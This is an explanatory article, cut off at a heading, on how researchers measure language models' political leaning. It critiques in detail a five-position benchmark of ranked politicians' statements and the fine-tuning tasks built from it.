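# Measuring the political leaning of language models with ranked political statements and related benchmarks

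## What it means to place a language model on a left-to-right scale

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. To measure its political leaning, researchers give it political tasks, such as ranking statements, accepting or rejecting propositions, or voting on bills, and convert the answers into a position between left and right. The practice is recent. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a literature search from February 2024 that found twelve papers that had given a language model the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire. The oldest was from January 2023. Researchers usually measure political leaning because they worry that a slanted model could influence society once millions of people use it.

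Much of this work measures only whether a model leans left or right. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) use a finer scale. They divide American politics into five positions (Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right) and test how far they can move a model among them. Their dataset of politicians' statements is one of several instruments, meaning procedures that turn answers into a political position.

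### Expressed positions, belief and bias

An expressed position is the stance a model states or chooses when asked, such as answering "agree" to a proposition about taxes. The term does not imply that the model holds a belief, since the observer sees only text. A model's leaning is the overall direction, left or right, of its expressed positions on a specified scale.

Political scientists work under much the same restriction with people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that they infer a senator's ideology from votes and a judge's from rulings, without access to what either privately thinks. A senator's vote for a bill counts as support even if it was cast to please the party leadership. The parallel is limited because people feel some pressure to be consistent. Contradictions bother them, they belong to parties, and they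 have reputations to keep. A model has none of these pressures, and its answers depend heavily on the prompt's wording and any role it assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore call their results role-conditioned, meaning that a score applies to a model under a particular set of instructions.

*A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (Joseph, Williams and Lazer, 2026) defines an ideology as a set of values, attitudes, beliefs and supporting reasons that a group of people think fit together. It treats a stated stance on an issue as behavior. Ideology shapes that behavior, but so do the speaker's social identity and choice of framing. Two people who both say "I support police reform" may have different ideologies if one says it because they think the courts treat Black defendants unfairly and the other because they think the police budget is too large.

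Most of the computing literature uses a different term, "political bias", which political scientists avoid. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the true value, so political bias would be the gap between a model's answers and the neutral answers. Aldahoul and colleagues object that nobody has a good definition of neutral. It could mean the midpoint between two parties, the view of the median voter, or a refusal to take sides, and each would put the scale's zero point in a different place. Ideology, understood as a pattern of expressed positions, can be measured without a zero point, by placing people on the same scale and seeing whose answers the model's answers resemble.

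### Turning votes into positions

The best-developed scales come from recorded votes. The standard method for the US Congress is NOMINATE, which *X-Politics* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 2009) explains by analogy with a road atlas. Someone with a ruler and compass can reconstruct a map from a table of driving distances between cities. For legislators, the distance between two members is their disagreement score, the share of votes on which they took opposite sides.

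| Legislator | Wealth tax | Higher minimum wage | Looser business rules | Corporate tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yea | Yea | Nay | Nay |
| Baker | Nay | Yea | Nay | Nay |
| Clark | Nay | Nay | Yea | Nay |
| Dunn | Nay | Nay | Yea | Yea |

Adams and Baker disagree on one of the four bills, which gives a distance of 0.25. Baker and Clark disagree on two (0.5), Clark and Dunn on one (0.25), and Adams and Dunn on all four (1.0). These distances fit a straight line exactly, with Adams at 0, Baker at 0.25, Clark at 0.75 and Dunn at 1. The calculation used no information about the content of the bills. Each bill also gets a cutting point on the line, with the yeas on one side and the nays on the other. The cutting point for the wealth tax falls between Adams and Baker.

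Suppose Adams votes against the minimum wage bill because the increase is too small. Adams, Baker and Clark are then all 0.5 apart from one another, which is impossible for three points on a line. The analyst must either add a second dimension or accept some error. The distance from Adams to Dunn also shrinks, from 1 to 0.75, so objecting from the left makes Adams look more like the member furthest to the right.

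Real methods allow for this kind of noise by making votes a matter of probability. In the model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, every legislator has an ideal point, the policy he or she likes best, and every vote offers a choice between two outcomes. The legislator tends to pick the nearer one, with a random disturbance. On a single dimension this gives

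P(yea) = Φ(βx − α)

where x is the legislator's ideal point, β measures how sharply the bill separates left from right (its sign gives the direction), α shifts the cutting point, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. At x = α/β the vote is a coin flip. Educational testers use the same equation under the name of item response model, with a pupil's ability in place of the ideal point and an exam question in place of the bill. The equation is indifferent to who is answering, which is why researchers can add a language model's yeas and nays to the table and estimate a position for it too.

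Clinton and colleagues correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes in the 106th House using a single axis. Such percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because many votes are lopsided. The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 votes to 20, and as McCarty and colleagues observe, guessing "yea" for every senator would have been right 78% of the time.

An analyst has to choose by convention where zero lies, how long a unit is, and which end is left, because the votes don't determine them. For example, the analyst can put Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1, or set the average member to zero. A model that scores 0 on the second scale is at the average of one legislature, which does not prove that it is neutral. The same is true of a model at the midpoint of the ideology score in the Cyprus study, which is based on the bills that members of Congress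 co-sponsor.

### Manifestos and expert surveys

Parliaments in different countries vote on different bills, so votes are of little help in comparing a Danish party with a Greek one. The Manifesto Project uses election manifestos instead, because it considers them a party's main authoritative statement of policy. Human coders assign every statement in a manifesto to one of 56 policy categories, of which 13 count as right, 13 as left, and 30 as neither. The project's left-right index, known as Rile, is the right share of the text minus the left share. A manifesto with 30% right-wing and 20% left-wing statements scores +10.

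Däubler and Benoit (2021), in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, compared Rile's fixed list with expert judgments of the same parties and found a correlation of 0.67 for Western democracies since 1972. When they used a statistical model to estimate each category's weight from the data, the correlation rose to 0.81. Some of Rile's choices looked doubtful. Support for expanding education, which Rile counts as left-wing, was not associated with left-wing positions, and opposition to multiculturalism, which Rile leaves out, was a good marker of the right.

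The expert judgments come from surveys such as the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which asks political scientists to place the parties of countries they know. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 609 specialists placed 279 parties in 31 countries. Experts can consider everything a party does, but they report perceptions, and a scale of perceptions works only if the people using it mean the same thing by "left" and "right".

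### What a single axis leaves out

A score near the middle is the hardest to interpret. Aldahoul and colleagues note that a voter can be moderate by having no opinions, mostly moderate ones, or strong opinions on both sides that cancel out. Political scientists still argue over which is most common. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A Political Spectrograph*, surveyed 508 Americans on 13 issues and found that answers varied most from issue to issue among people who placed themselves near the center, which suggests mixed views. The same people came out more moderate, and somewhat more liberal, when scored on their agreement with specific policies than when they placed themselves on the scale. One should expect a model's score to depend on the instrument too.

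Economic and cultural issues also don't always divide people in the same way. In the US Congress from about 1937 to 1970, race and civil rights split the parties internally, and McCarty and colleagues needed a second dimension to describe the voting. Rovny and colleagues find practically no correlation in Europe today between a party's economic position and its stance on European integration. Hungary's Fidesz and Poland's PiS are radical-right parties that lean left on economics, while Spain's Vox is right-wing on both culture and economics. A model whose answers favored a generous welfare state and closed borders could score in the middle of a single left-right axis, next to models that gave almost none of the same answers.

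Barberá, Bauer and colleagues (2017), in *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, warn that respondents differ in what they associate with "left" and "right", and that the scale misleads if those associations vary systematically between groups. The problem is serious enough in Brazil, South Africa and Hong Kong that Hanretty (2025), in *How many people, in which countries, can use the left-right scale?*, advises against using the scale to compare voters with politicians there. Specialists seem to agree more about what the scale means, at least on economics. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions*, correcting for differences in how experts read the scale barely changed the results (raw and corrected scores correlated at 0.992), although the discrepancies were larger between world regions than within them.

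On an American benchmark, "center" means the center of American politics, and a model that scores there might be well to the left or right of center in Denmark or Brazil.

The Political Compass, a website whose questionnaire many studies of models use, addresses part of this criticism by limiting left and right to economics and adding a separate social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Its test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers then gives a coordinate on each scale.

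### The models and their settings

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Further training on requests and suitable replies produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests as an assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as helpful replies or one party's speeches. Paschalides and colleagues use "base model" more loosely, for any model before their own fine-tuning.

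A persona prompt, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. It tells the model to answer as a given kind of person or as someone with a given ideology, such as a conservative voter, and its effect ends when the prompt is removed.

Temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over the next word given the words so far. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 and "disagree" 0.4. At temperature 1, it will answer "agree" in about six runs out of ten. At 0.5, the probability of "agree" rises to about 0.69, and at 0 the model answers "agree" every time. Röttger and colleagues and Aldahoul and colleagues both set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers, but at that setting a model split 51 to 49 on a question looks exactly like one split 99 to 1.

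### Default position, steering and knowledge

Studies of political leaning ask three different questions, and readers (sometimes researchers too) easily take an answer to one for an answer to another.

A left-to-right score can describe a model's default position, meaning where it stands with no persona and no extra training. This position is the most relevant to public worry about slanted chatbots, since most users never ask for a persona. It can differ even between models in the same family. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the larger of two Aya Expanse models gave answers further toward the libertarian left than the smaller one did. The default is also hard to isolate. Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to pretend to be a member of Congress, a judge or a voter, which assigns a role but no ideology. They then repeated the analysis without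 the role and reached broadly the same conclusions.

Where a model can be moved is a separate question from where it sits by default. Persona prompts and fine-tuning both test how a model can be moved, which is the main concern of the Cyprus study. A model that argues like a conservative on request has shown that it can follow the request, but its default may lie anywhere. Comparing answers with and without a persona can still be informative. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families answered much the same way under a centrist persona as under none, even though their answers to the individual propositions gave libertarian-left coordinates. This similarity could mean that the models reproduce a notion of "centrist" that the test's designers would place on the left, or that the persona prompt did very little.

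The remaining question is whether a model knows where others stand. In 2023, O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-4 to rate Bernie Sanders on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and it suggested somewhere between −6 and −8. They also had an older model, GPT-3.5, score the members of the US Senate, and the scores correlated highly with those that NOMINATE derives from votes. These results don't show whether either model leans toward Sanders, because a model can know a politician's position without sharing it. That knowledge can also be partial. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) gave seven models 100 prompts about eight parties in two countries. Some prompts asked how much weight a single party gives to an issue, and others asked which of a country's four parties gives it the most and the least. According to the paper's subtitle, models can order party positions that they cannot place. A ranking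 task calls for that ability to order, so a model could do well on one with only a rough idea of where each party stands and no preference among them.

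## How politicians' statements become a five-position benchmark

A ranking task requires someone to decide the correct order of the statements. The Manifesto Project relies on human coders for such decisions, but Paschalides and colleagues automated nearly all of them. They collected politicians' statements from a website, gave each statement its speaker's political label, had a language model rewrite it, and used a program to choose which statements to group together. Each finished item is a quintuplet, a set of five statements on one issue with one from each position of the five-position spectrum. Models then rank the five from most to least agreeable.

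### The statements and the five positions

OnTheIssues is a website that compiles the views of US politicians from speeches, newspapers, press releases and online posts. Paschalides and colleagues scraped 250,760 statements from it, by 447 politicians on 65 topics, or about 560 per politician. The examples they print are as short as headlines, such as "Abolish the death penalty." Earlier researchers often had a model like GPT-4o invent political questions and answers. Paschalides and colleagues wanted real opinions because invented ones lack variety. Some of the real opinions are unexpected, such as one politician's view that "gay contracts" are okay but gay marriage is offensive.

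The website usually gives a politician's party but no finer position, so Paschalides and colleagues had to supply one. They define the Progressive-Left as wanting immediate, uncompromising reform of whole systems ("Ban fossil fuels immediately"), and the Left-Wing as pursuing progressive goals in phases. The Center seeks bipartisan solutions. The Right-Wing holds mainstream conservative values with some flexibility, and the Conservative-Right puts ideological purity above compromise. Under these definitions, Left-Wing and Progressive-Left politicians may want the same things and differ only in how quickly they want them. A measure that separates the two would have to detect willingness to compromise, and the one the researchers chose does so indirectly at best.

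### Scoring politicians by the bills they sign

GovTrack, a website that tracks the US Congress, gives members an ideology score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The score is based on co-sponsorship, the practice of adding one's name to a colleague's bill. According to *Ideology Analysis of Members of Congress* (2017), members' scores are closer together when they co-sponsor more similar sets of bills.

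The calculation starts from four to six years of records. The analyst builds a square table P with one row and one column per member. The entry P[i, j] is the number of times member i co-sponsored a bill that member j introduced, and the diagonal entry P[i, i] is the number of bills that i introduced. Here is a small example with four members:

| Signs or introduces | Adams's bills | Baker's bills | Clark's bills | Dunn's bills |
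|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Baker | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clark | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dunn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Next comes singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a table into underlying patterns and sorts them by strength:

P = U · S · Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a pattern that gives every member a number, and S holds the strength of each pattern. In the example, the strongest pattern (strength 9) gives all four members the same number, 0.5, and reflects only that everybody writes and signs bills. The next pattern (strength 5) separates the two camps, giving Adams and Baker −0.5 and Clark and Dunn 0.5. GovTrack's ideology score is this second pattern rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and like NOMINATE, it doesn't require anyone to read the bills.

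Suppose a fifth member, Evans, introduces one bill that nobody signs, and signs nobody else's. Evans scores 0 on the second pattern, which becomes 0.5 on the stretched scale, the exact middle of the spectrum, without having done anything bipartisan. No real member is likely to be this idle, but if an analyst follows the steps as Paschalides and colleagues list them, having few bills and signatures will tend to pull a member toward the middle. On the first pattern, which mostly tracks activity, their appendix reports an average of 0.44 for Center politicians, compared with 0.68 for the Progressive-Left and 0.57 for the Left-Wing. The Right-Wing average is nearly as low as the Center's, at 0.45, so inactivity can't fully explain who ends up in the middle.

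Co-sponsorship is also a noisier signal of ideology than voting. In *Helping a Friend or Supporting a Cause?*, Russo, Gote and colleagues (2023) find that some co-sponsorship expresses support for a colleague and some for what the bill would do. Talbert and Potoski applied NOMINATE to floor votes and co-sponsorships from two Congresses of the 1990s. One dimension was enough to describe the votes, but co-sponsorship needed at least three and perhaps five. The first co-sponsorship dimension was the familiar one of party and ideology, so the data do contain a left-right score, but it leaves out more of what members do than a score from votes would. GovTrack warns in its *2019 Report Cards* that the scores "fluctuate significantly over time" because the data are limited, and it gives no margin of error.

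### Five groups from one score

Paschalides and colleagues used k-means clustering to group the politicians' scores into five positions. The algorithm places five centers on the scale, then assigns each politician to the nearest center and moves each center to the average of its group. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The resulting borders between positions were 0.22, 0.39, 0.64 and 0.85.

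| Position | Ideology score | Statements | Question-answer pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | 0 to 0.22 | 30,363 | 6,843 | 1,275 |
| Left-Wing | 0.22 to 0.39 | 24,621 | 3,743 | 1,290 |
| Center | 0.39 to 0.64 | 5,678 | 2,093 | 1,300 |
| Right-Wing | 0.64 to 0.85 | 19,450 | 4,728 | 1,298 |
| Conservative-Right | 0.85 to 1 | 23,748 | 4,411 | 1,275 |
| Total | | 103,860 | 21,818 | 6,438 |

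The Center is by far the smallest group, with about 5% of the labeled statements, although its band is the widest of the five. The researchers scraped 250,760 statements but report positions for only 103,860, and they don't explain what happened to the other 146,900.

K-means can divide any set of numbers into five groups, so the groups need to be checked against another source. Paschalides and colleagues compared them with what they call the actual labels from GovTrack. The Fowlkes-Mallows score was 0.82. It combines the proportion of politician pairs in the same cluster that also share a label with the proportion of pairs sharing a label that are also in the same cluster. Homogeneity, which reaches 1 when no cluster mixes labels, was 0.75. Completeness, which reaches 1 when no label is spread over several clusters, was 0.77. Recall was lowest for the Center, where the score bands captured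 74% of the politicians with that label, compared with 95% for the Progressive-Left.

These figures are respectable, but the comparison is weak. Ballotpedia's *GovTrack's Political Spectrum & Legislative Leadership ranking* lists the 18 labels that GovTrack gave to members of the 2011–2012 Congress, including "rank-and-file Democrat", "far-right Republican leader" and "lonely far-left Democrat". Many of them mix ideology with leadership, and Paschalides and colleagues don't explain how they converted GovTrack's labels into their own five. GovTrack also derived its labels from co-sponsorship, so a good match shows that two ways of dividing the same kind of score roughly agree. The same applies to their example of Kamala Harris, whose score of 0.0662 puts her in the Progressive-Left and whom GovTrack listed among the "most politically left" senators. Neither comparison shows whether the Progressive-Left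 group wants faster or less compromising reform than the Left-Wing group. The researchers would have needed evidence from another source, such as expert ratings, to establish that.

Such evidence might not agree. Tausanovitch and Warshaw's *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress* examined six recent measures of where congressional candidates stand. Its main finding is the title of PoliSciData's summary, *Candidate Ideology Scores Rarely Agree Within Parties*. Most measures easily distinguish Democrats from Republicans. However, the border between Progressive-Left and Left-Wing runs mostly through the Democratic Party, and the border between Right-Wing and Conservative-Right mostly through the Republican Party. These two borders, which make the dataset finer than a left-right one, are the hardest to defend.

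### Every statement inherits its speaker's label

Every statement gets the position assigned to the politician who made it, whatever its content. This causes a problem with Joe Biden's statements on abortion. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025), a preprint of the same study, gives their dates, which the published version omits. His July 2007 statement was "Allow women to choose, but no federal funding," and his July 2019 statement was "Unequivocal support for abortion rights." Most readers would put the 2007 statement to the right of the 2019 one, but both have the same label. Biden also left the Senate in January 2009, so any co-sponsorship score for him is based on a record that ended ten years before the later statement.

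A politician's words and legislative record can diverge even within the same period, as Barack Obama's did. *An Update on the Presidential Square Wave (July 2015)* (2015), from Voteview, which publishes NOMINATE scores, uses Obama's declared positions on votes in Congress and puts him at −0.343, making him the second most moderate Democratic president since the Second World War. OnTheIssues, which codes presidents' statements on issues, placed him much further left. Voteview suspects the difference comes from votes on judicial appointments, national security and trade, where many Republicans sided with him. The Cyprus dataset takes its statements from OnTheIssues and its labels from legislative behavior, so a politician's label can differ from the position their statements suggest.

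In some quintuplets the labels make distinctions that the text doesn't contain. Paschalides and colleagues print this example on the Affordable Care Act, or ObamaCare:

| Position | Statement |
|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | I am in favor of universal not-for-profit health care. |
| Left-Wing | I advocate for accessible and affordable healthcare. |
| Center | Healthcare should be both affordable and accessible. |
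| Right-Wing | I am against any federal health care takeover. |
| Conservative-Right | I oppose ObamaCare and prefer private insurance. |

The Left-Wing and Center statements mean the same thing, but the answer key for a Progressive-Left ranking puts the Left-Wing one second and the Center one third. A model that swaps them loses marks for failing to guess who was speaking. The two statements from the right are also hard to order by content, since a politician could easily hold both views.

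Labeling by speaker has the advantage that the labels don't depend on the researchers' own politics or on another language model, whose biases could affect the test. Over thousands of statements, the average Conservative-Right statement is surely to the right of the average Left-Wing one. But each quintuplet has only one statement per position, so a single mislabeled statement spoils that item.

### Rewriting by GPT-4o

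Many entries on OnTheIssues state a policy without expressing a personal opinion, and none comes with a question. Paschalides and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each entry in the first person, using words such as "support" or "oppose", and write a neutral question for it. For example, "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", with the question "What is your stance on the death penalty?"

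The rewriting gives all five positions a similar style, which makes it harder for a model to recognize a speaker by phrasing, but it can also change what the politician meant. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to convert votes and survey results into opinions, so a vote cast out of party loyalty becomes a personal belief. One of the prompt's worked examples slightly changes the position, turning a ban on abortion after 20 weeks "except for maternal life" into a ban "except in cases endangering life". Paschalides and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten statements, and they mark the questions about crowdsourcing and human subjects in their ethics checklist as not applicable.

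Cleaning and removing duplicates left 21,818 question-answer pairs, about a fifth of the labeled statements. 37% of the Center statements remained but only 15% of the Left-Wing ones, which narrowed the gap in size between the two groups without closing it.

### Choosing five statements that belong together

The statements in a quintuplet should address the same subject, so the program first sorts the rewritten statements by issue and then into smaller clusters by meaning. To compare meanings, it uses a sentence transformer, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and sentences with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. With a threshold of 0.7, the program found 2,847 clusters, such as one on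 background checks within gun control. The researchers describe the members of a cluster as at least "70% semantically similar", but a cosine of 0.7 does not mean that two sentences share 70% of their meaning, and the choice of threshold is a matter of judgment.

This kind of similarity depends largely on subject and vocabulary, which helps here because "I support background checks" and "I oppose background checks" can fall into the same cluster. But the sides often discuss an issue in different terms. If progressives talk about background checks and conservatives about the Second Amendment, their most typical statements may never appear in the same quintuplet.

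To choose among the statements in a cluster, the program measures how strongly they conflict. It uses a version of RoBERTa, an older language model, trained on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. For any two sentences, this classifier estimates the probability that one follows from the other, that one contradicts the other, or that neither is the case. The contradiction score is the probability that one contradicts the other. The score was 0.7387 for the statement about gay contracts and one by a politician who accepted the Supreme Court's ruling and had attended a gay wedding.

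The program then gives the whole quintuplet a score. Number the statements from 1 (Progressive-Left) to 5 (Conservative-Right), and write c(qᵢ, qⱼ) for the contradiction score of statements i and j. Then

score(q) = Σ c(qᵢ, qⱼ) · wᵢⱼ, summed over all ten pairs with i < j,

where wᵢⱼ is −1 for neighbors on the spectrum and otherwise equals the distance |i − j|. Contradictions between neighbors lower the score, and contradictions between distant positions raise it.

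Suppose that all neighbors have a contradiction score of 0.1, and that pairs at distances 2, 3 and 4 have scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Distance | Pairs | Contradiction score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

The total is 8.8. Possible scores range from −4, when only neighbors contradict each other, to 16, when all pairs except neighbors do.

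The program starts with a random quintuplet from a cluster. It replaces one statement at random with another from the same position, recalculates the score, and keeps the change if the score has gone up. It repeats this for a set number of rounds or until it finds no more improvements. Paschalides and colleagues call the procedure "brute force optimization", although it doesn't try every combination. With 20 candidates per position, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, quintuplets to check. The search can get stuck at a quintuplet that no single swap improves, even if changing two statements at once would. The starting point can therefore affect the result. It is random in the paper, but in their conference poster the researchers start with a strongly contradictory pair from the two ends of the spectrum and fill in the middle afterwards.

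### What the contradiction scores can confirm

The search produced 2,362 quintuplets, with these average contradiction scores:

| | Left-Wing | Center | Right-Wing | Conservative-Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | 0.194 | 0.392 | 0.472 | 0.470 |
| Left-Wing | | 0.281 | 0.399 | 0.490 |
| Center | | | 0.221 | 0.321 |
| Right-Wing | | | | 0.169 |

Neighboring positions average 0.22, and positions two steps apart average 0.37. Paschalides and colleagues take this rise as confirmation that their method captures the expected opposition between ideologies. But some rise was almost guaranteed, because the program kept a statement only if it made neighboring positions agree more or distant positions disagree more.

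The pattern proves little, because it can appear even when the position labels carry no information. Suppose the five groups have identical politics, with half the statements in each group supporting a tax and half opposing it. Suppose also that a supporting and an opposing statement always get a contradiction score of 1, and any other pair gets 0. The search can still pick supporting statements for the first three positions and opposing ones for the last two, which gives a score of 13 out of 16. The reverse choice, with opposing statements on the left and supporting ones on the right, also scores 13, because the formula treats the two ends of the spectrum the same way. By comparison, the averages in the table give a score of about 6.1.

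The check is only partly circular, because the search can choose only from statements that politicians in each group made. If no Progressive-Left politician had opposed gun control, the search could not find a statement from that group opposing it. A fairer test would compare the final averages with those of random quintuplets before the search, or rerun the search after shuffling the position labels. If shuffled labels gave a similar table, the averages would not be evidence about ideology. Paschalides and colleagues report neither comparison.

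Contradiction scores stop rising at the far end of the scale. Progressive-Left statements contradict Conservative-Right statements (0.470) no more than they contradict Right-Wing ones (0.472), and Left-Wing statements contradict Conservative-Right ones slightly more (0.490). This is despite the formula giving the largest weight to the pair at the two ends. The likely reason is that contradiction measures whether two statements can both be true, not how far apart they are politically. Once one politician supports a ban and another opposes it, a more radical opponent can't contradict the first any further. Neighboring positions can also contradict each other outright. Paschalides and colleagues define the Progressive-Left by uncompromising reform and the Left-Wing by gradual reform, and their own examples, an immediate ban on fossil fuels and a transition over a decade, are incompatible policies.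 By selecting against such pairs, the search may discard the quintuplets that best show the difference between the two positions.

### From one quintuplet to five rankings

The correct order depends on which position's ranking the model has to reproduce. For each position, Paschalides and colleagues put that position's own statement first and sort the other four by agreement with it. They say they sort by the same weighted quantity as before, the contradiction score times w. The minus sign for neighbors causes trouble in sorting, though it made sense for choosing a quintuplet.

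In the Center's ranking, the average contradiction scores above give the Left-Wing statement a value of −0.281, the Right-Wing statement −0.221, the Conservative-Right statement 2 × 0.321 = 0.642, and the Progressive-Left statement 2 × 0.392 = 0.784. Neighbors rank near the top only if a lower number means more agreement. On that reading, the Left-Wing statement comes second and the Right-Wing statement third, even though the Center statement contradicts the Left-Wing one more than the Right-Wing one. The same reversal affects the Left-Wing and Right-Wing rankings, since these positions also have a neighbor on each side. It does not affect the Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right rankings, since those positions have only one neighbor each.

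The weights also impose much of the expected order regardless of the text. A neighboring position's number is always zero or lower, and a more distant position's is always zero or higher, so the Left-Wing statement comes second in a Progressive-Left ranking even if the two contradict each other and the Center statement contradicts neither. The contradiction scores do affect the order of the more distant positions, but not always helpfully. The poster shows a Conservative-Right ranking of the ObamaCare statements in which universal not-for-profit health care comes fourth and "accessible and affordable healthcare" comes last. A conservative who prefers private insurance would presumably object more to the former. If the sorting rule produced this ranking, the classifier must have given the blander statement a contradiction score more than four thirds as high as the other's, enough to outweigh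 the difference in weights.

Paschalides and colleagues may have used plain contradiction scores for this step and described it loosely. The written rule doesn't make this clear, but a user could check with the released code and lists by recomputing the contradiction scores for the Center's lists and counting how often the more contradictory neighbor comes first. If it does in nearly every list, then the answer key for three of the five positions has its second and third places reversed by the researchers' own measure of agreement.

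### Counts that don't match, and the released data

If every quintuplet gave one ranking per position, the 2,362 quintuplets would yield 2,362 lists for each position and 11,810 in all. Paschalides and colleagues report between 1,275 and 1,300 lists per position and 6,438 in all, about 55% of that total, and don't explain the difference. Holding out a fifth of the lists for testing can't account for it, since that would still leave about 1,890 per position. They may have removed duplicates or poor quintuplets at a later stage. Elsewhere in the paper they give 1,275 lists for every position, the smallest of the five counts in their table, so 1,275 may be the number of quintuplets with a complete set of rankings.

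Every quintuplet needs a Center statement, but there are 2,362 quintuplets and only 2,093 Center statements in the cleaned data. If the program drew on the cleaned data, it must have used some Center statements more than once. The same statement could then appear in both the training and test lists, and a model could do well on the test partly by memorizing statements from training. The researchers don't mention a limit on reuse.

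The data and models are public on Hugging Face in a 20-item collection called *LLM Nuanced Ideological Manipulation*, and the code is on GitHub. The documentation is thin. Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge in their checklist that they wrote no datasheet, the standard form that records how a dataset was made and what it is suited for. In their answer about consent, they describe the data as coming from YouTube videos, although the statements come from OnTheIssues. The most useful addition for anyone reusing the rankings would be a sample of quintuplets ordered by people who haven't seen the labels. If readers familiar with American politics can't recover the intended order, we learn little about a model when it also fails to.

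## The ranking, cloze, instruction and bill tasks, and how they are scored

Paschalides and colleagues built their dataset both to measure models and to change them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each of the five positions on the political spectrum, in two stages. The first stage pushed the copy toward the left, the center or the right, and the second pushed it toward its specific position. The ranked lists are one of five kinds of training material.

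| Task | What the model receives | What it should produce | Source | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement ranking | Five statements on one issue | The same five in order of agreement | OnTheIssues | 6,438 lists | Training (stage 2) and assessment |
| Question answering | A political question | An answer from one position | OnTheIssues, rewritten by GPT-4o | 21,818 pairs | Training (both stages) |
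| Manifesto cloze | A sentence with blanks | The completed sentence | Party manifestos and GPT-4o | 2,337 sentences | Training (stage 1) |
| IdeoINST | A request for an opinion | A left-leaning or right-leaning reply | GPT-4 | 11,043 pairs | Training (probably stage 1) |
| Bill comprehension | A bill's title, policy area and text | A list of the bill's subjects | Congressional Research Service | 3,264 bills | Training (stage 1) |

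Statement ranking is the only one of these tasks that the researchers also use to assess the finished models. Their other assessments are four political questionnaires and a simulation in which the models decide whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills. They report no scores for cloze completion, IdeoINST or bill comprehension, so we can't judge any model's political leaning directly from those tasks.

### Questions and answers

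The question-answering task uses the rewritten statements directly. For example, when asked "What is your stance on gun control?", the Progressive-Left copy learns to answer that it strongly supports universal background checks, a ban on assault weapons and mandatory waiting periods.

GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a particular statement, so the copies don't necessarily train on the same questions. For example, a statement in favor of banning abortion after 20 weeks produced a question about that cutoff, which a general statement of support for abortion rights probably would not. The Progressive-Left copy also has more than three times as many question-answer pairs as the Center copy. If the Center copy is the least convincing, a shortage of examples is one possible reason.

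### Manifesto sentences with missing words

A cloze is a passage with some words removed for the reader to fill in. For the left and right versions, Paschalides and colleagues took 819 sentences from Democratic manifestos and 718 from Republican ones in the Manifesto Project's collection. A program cleaned the sentences and labeled each word by part of speech. It then found phrases in which a first-person pronoun is followed by a verb or adverb, such as "we believe", and replaced them with blanks, because such phrases usually introduce an opinion.

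The printed example doesn't quite follow this procedure. It reads "We believe in a ___ approach to economic policy that prioritizes ___ over ___", and the Republican answer is a free-market approach that prioritizes individual liberty over government intervention. The blanks are well chosen because they fall on the words that carry the ideology, but the written procedure would have removed something closer to "we believe". Anyone rebuilding the task would need the released data as a guide. The conference poster doesn't help with the numbers because it mistakenly lists the question-answering counts under the manifesto task.

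GPT-4o wrote the centrist sentences, 30 for each of 25 policies. That should make 750, but the researchers report 800. The prompt gave one example to imitate, a call for Congress to have the right to approve new national monuments, and it's hard to see what makes that centrist. The Center copy is therefore trained on GPT-4o's version of centrism, while the other copies are trained on text that parties wrote, and it may pick up GPT-4o's style along with the politics. This is an odd choice, since the researchers avoided invented opinions elsewhere.

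The cloze task has only three categories, so a model can't learn the difference between the Progressive-Left and the Left-Wing from it. The task could measure left-right leaning if someone gave the sentences to a model that hadn't been trained on them and recorded which party's words it filled in. But the remaining words would often reveal the party, and a model that recognized a Republican sentence might fill in Republican words whatever its own leaning.

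### IdeoINST and the study behind it

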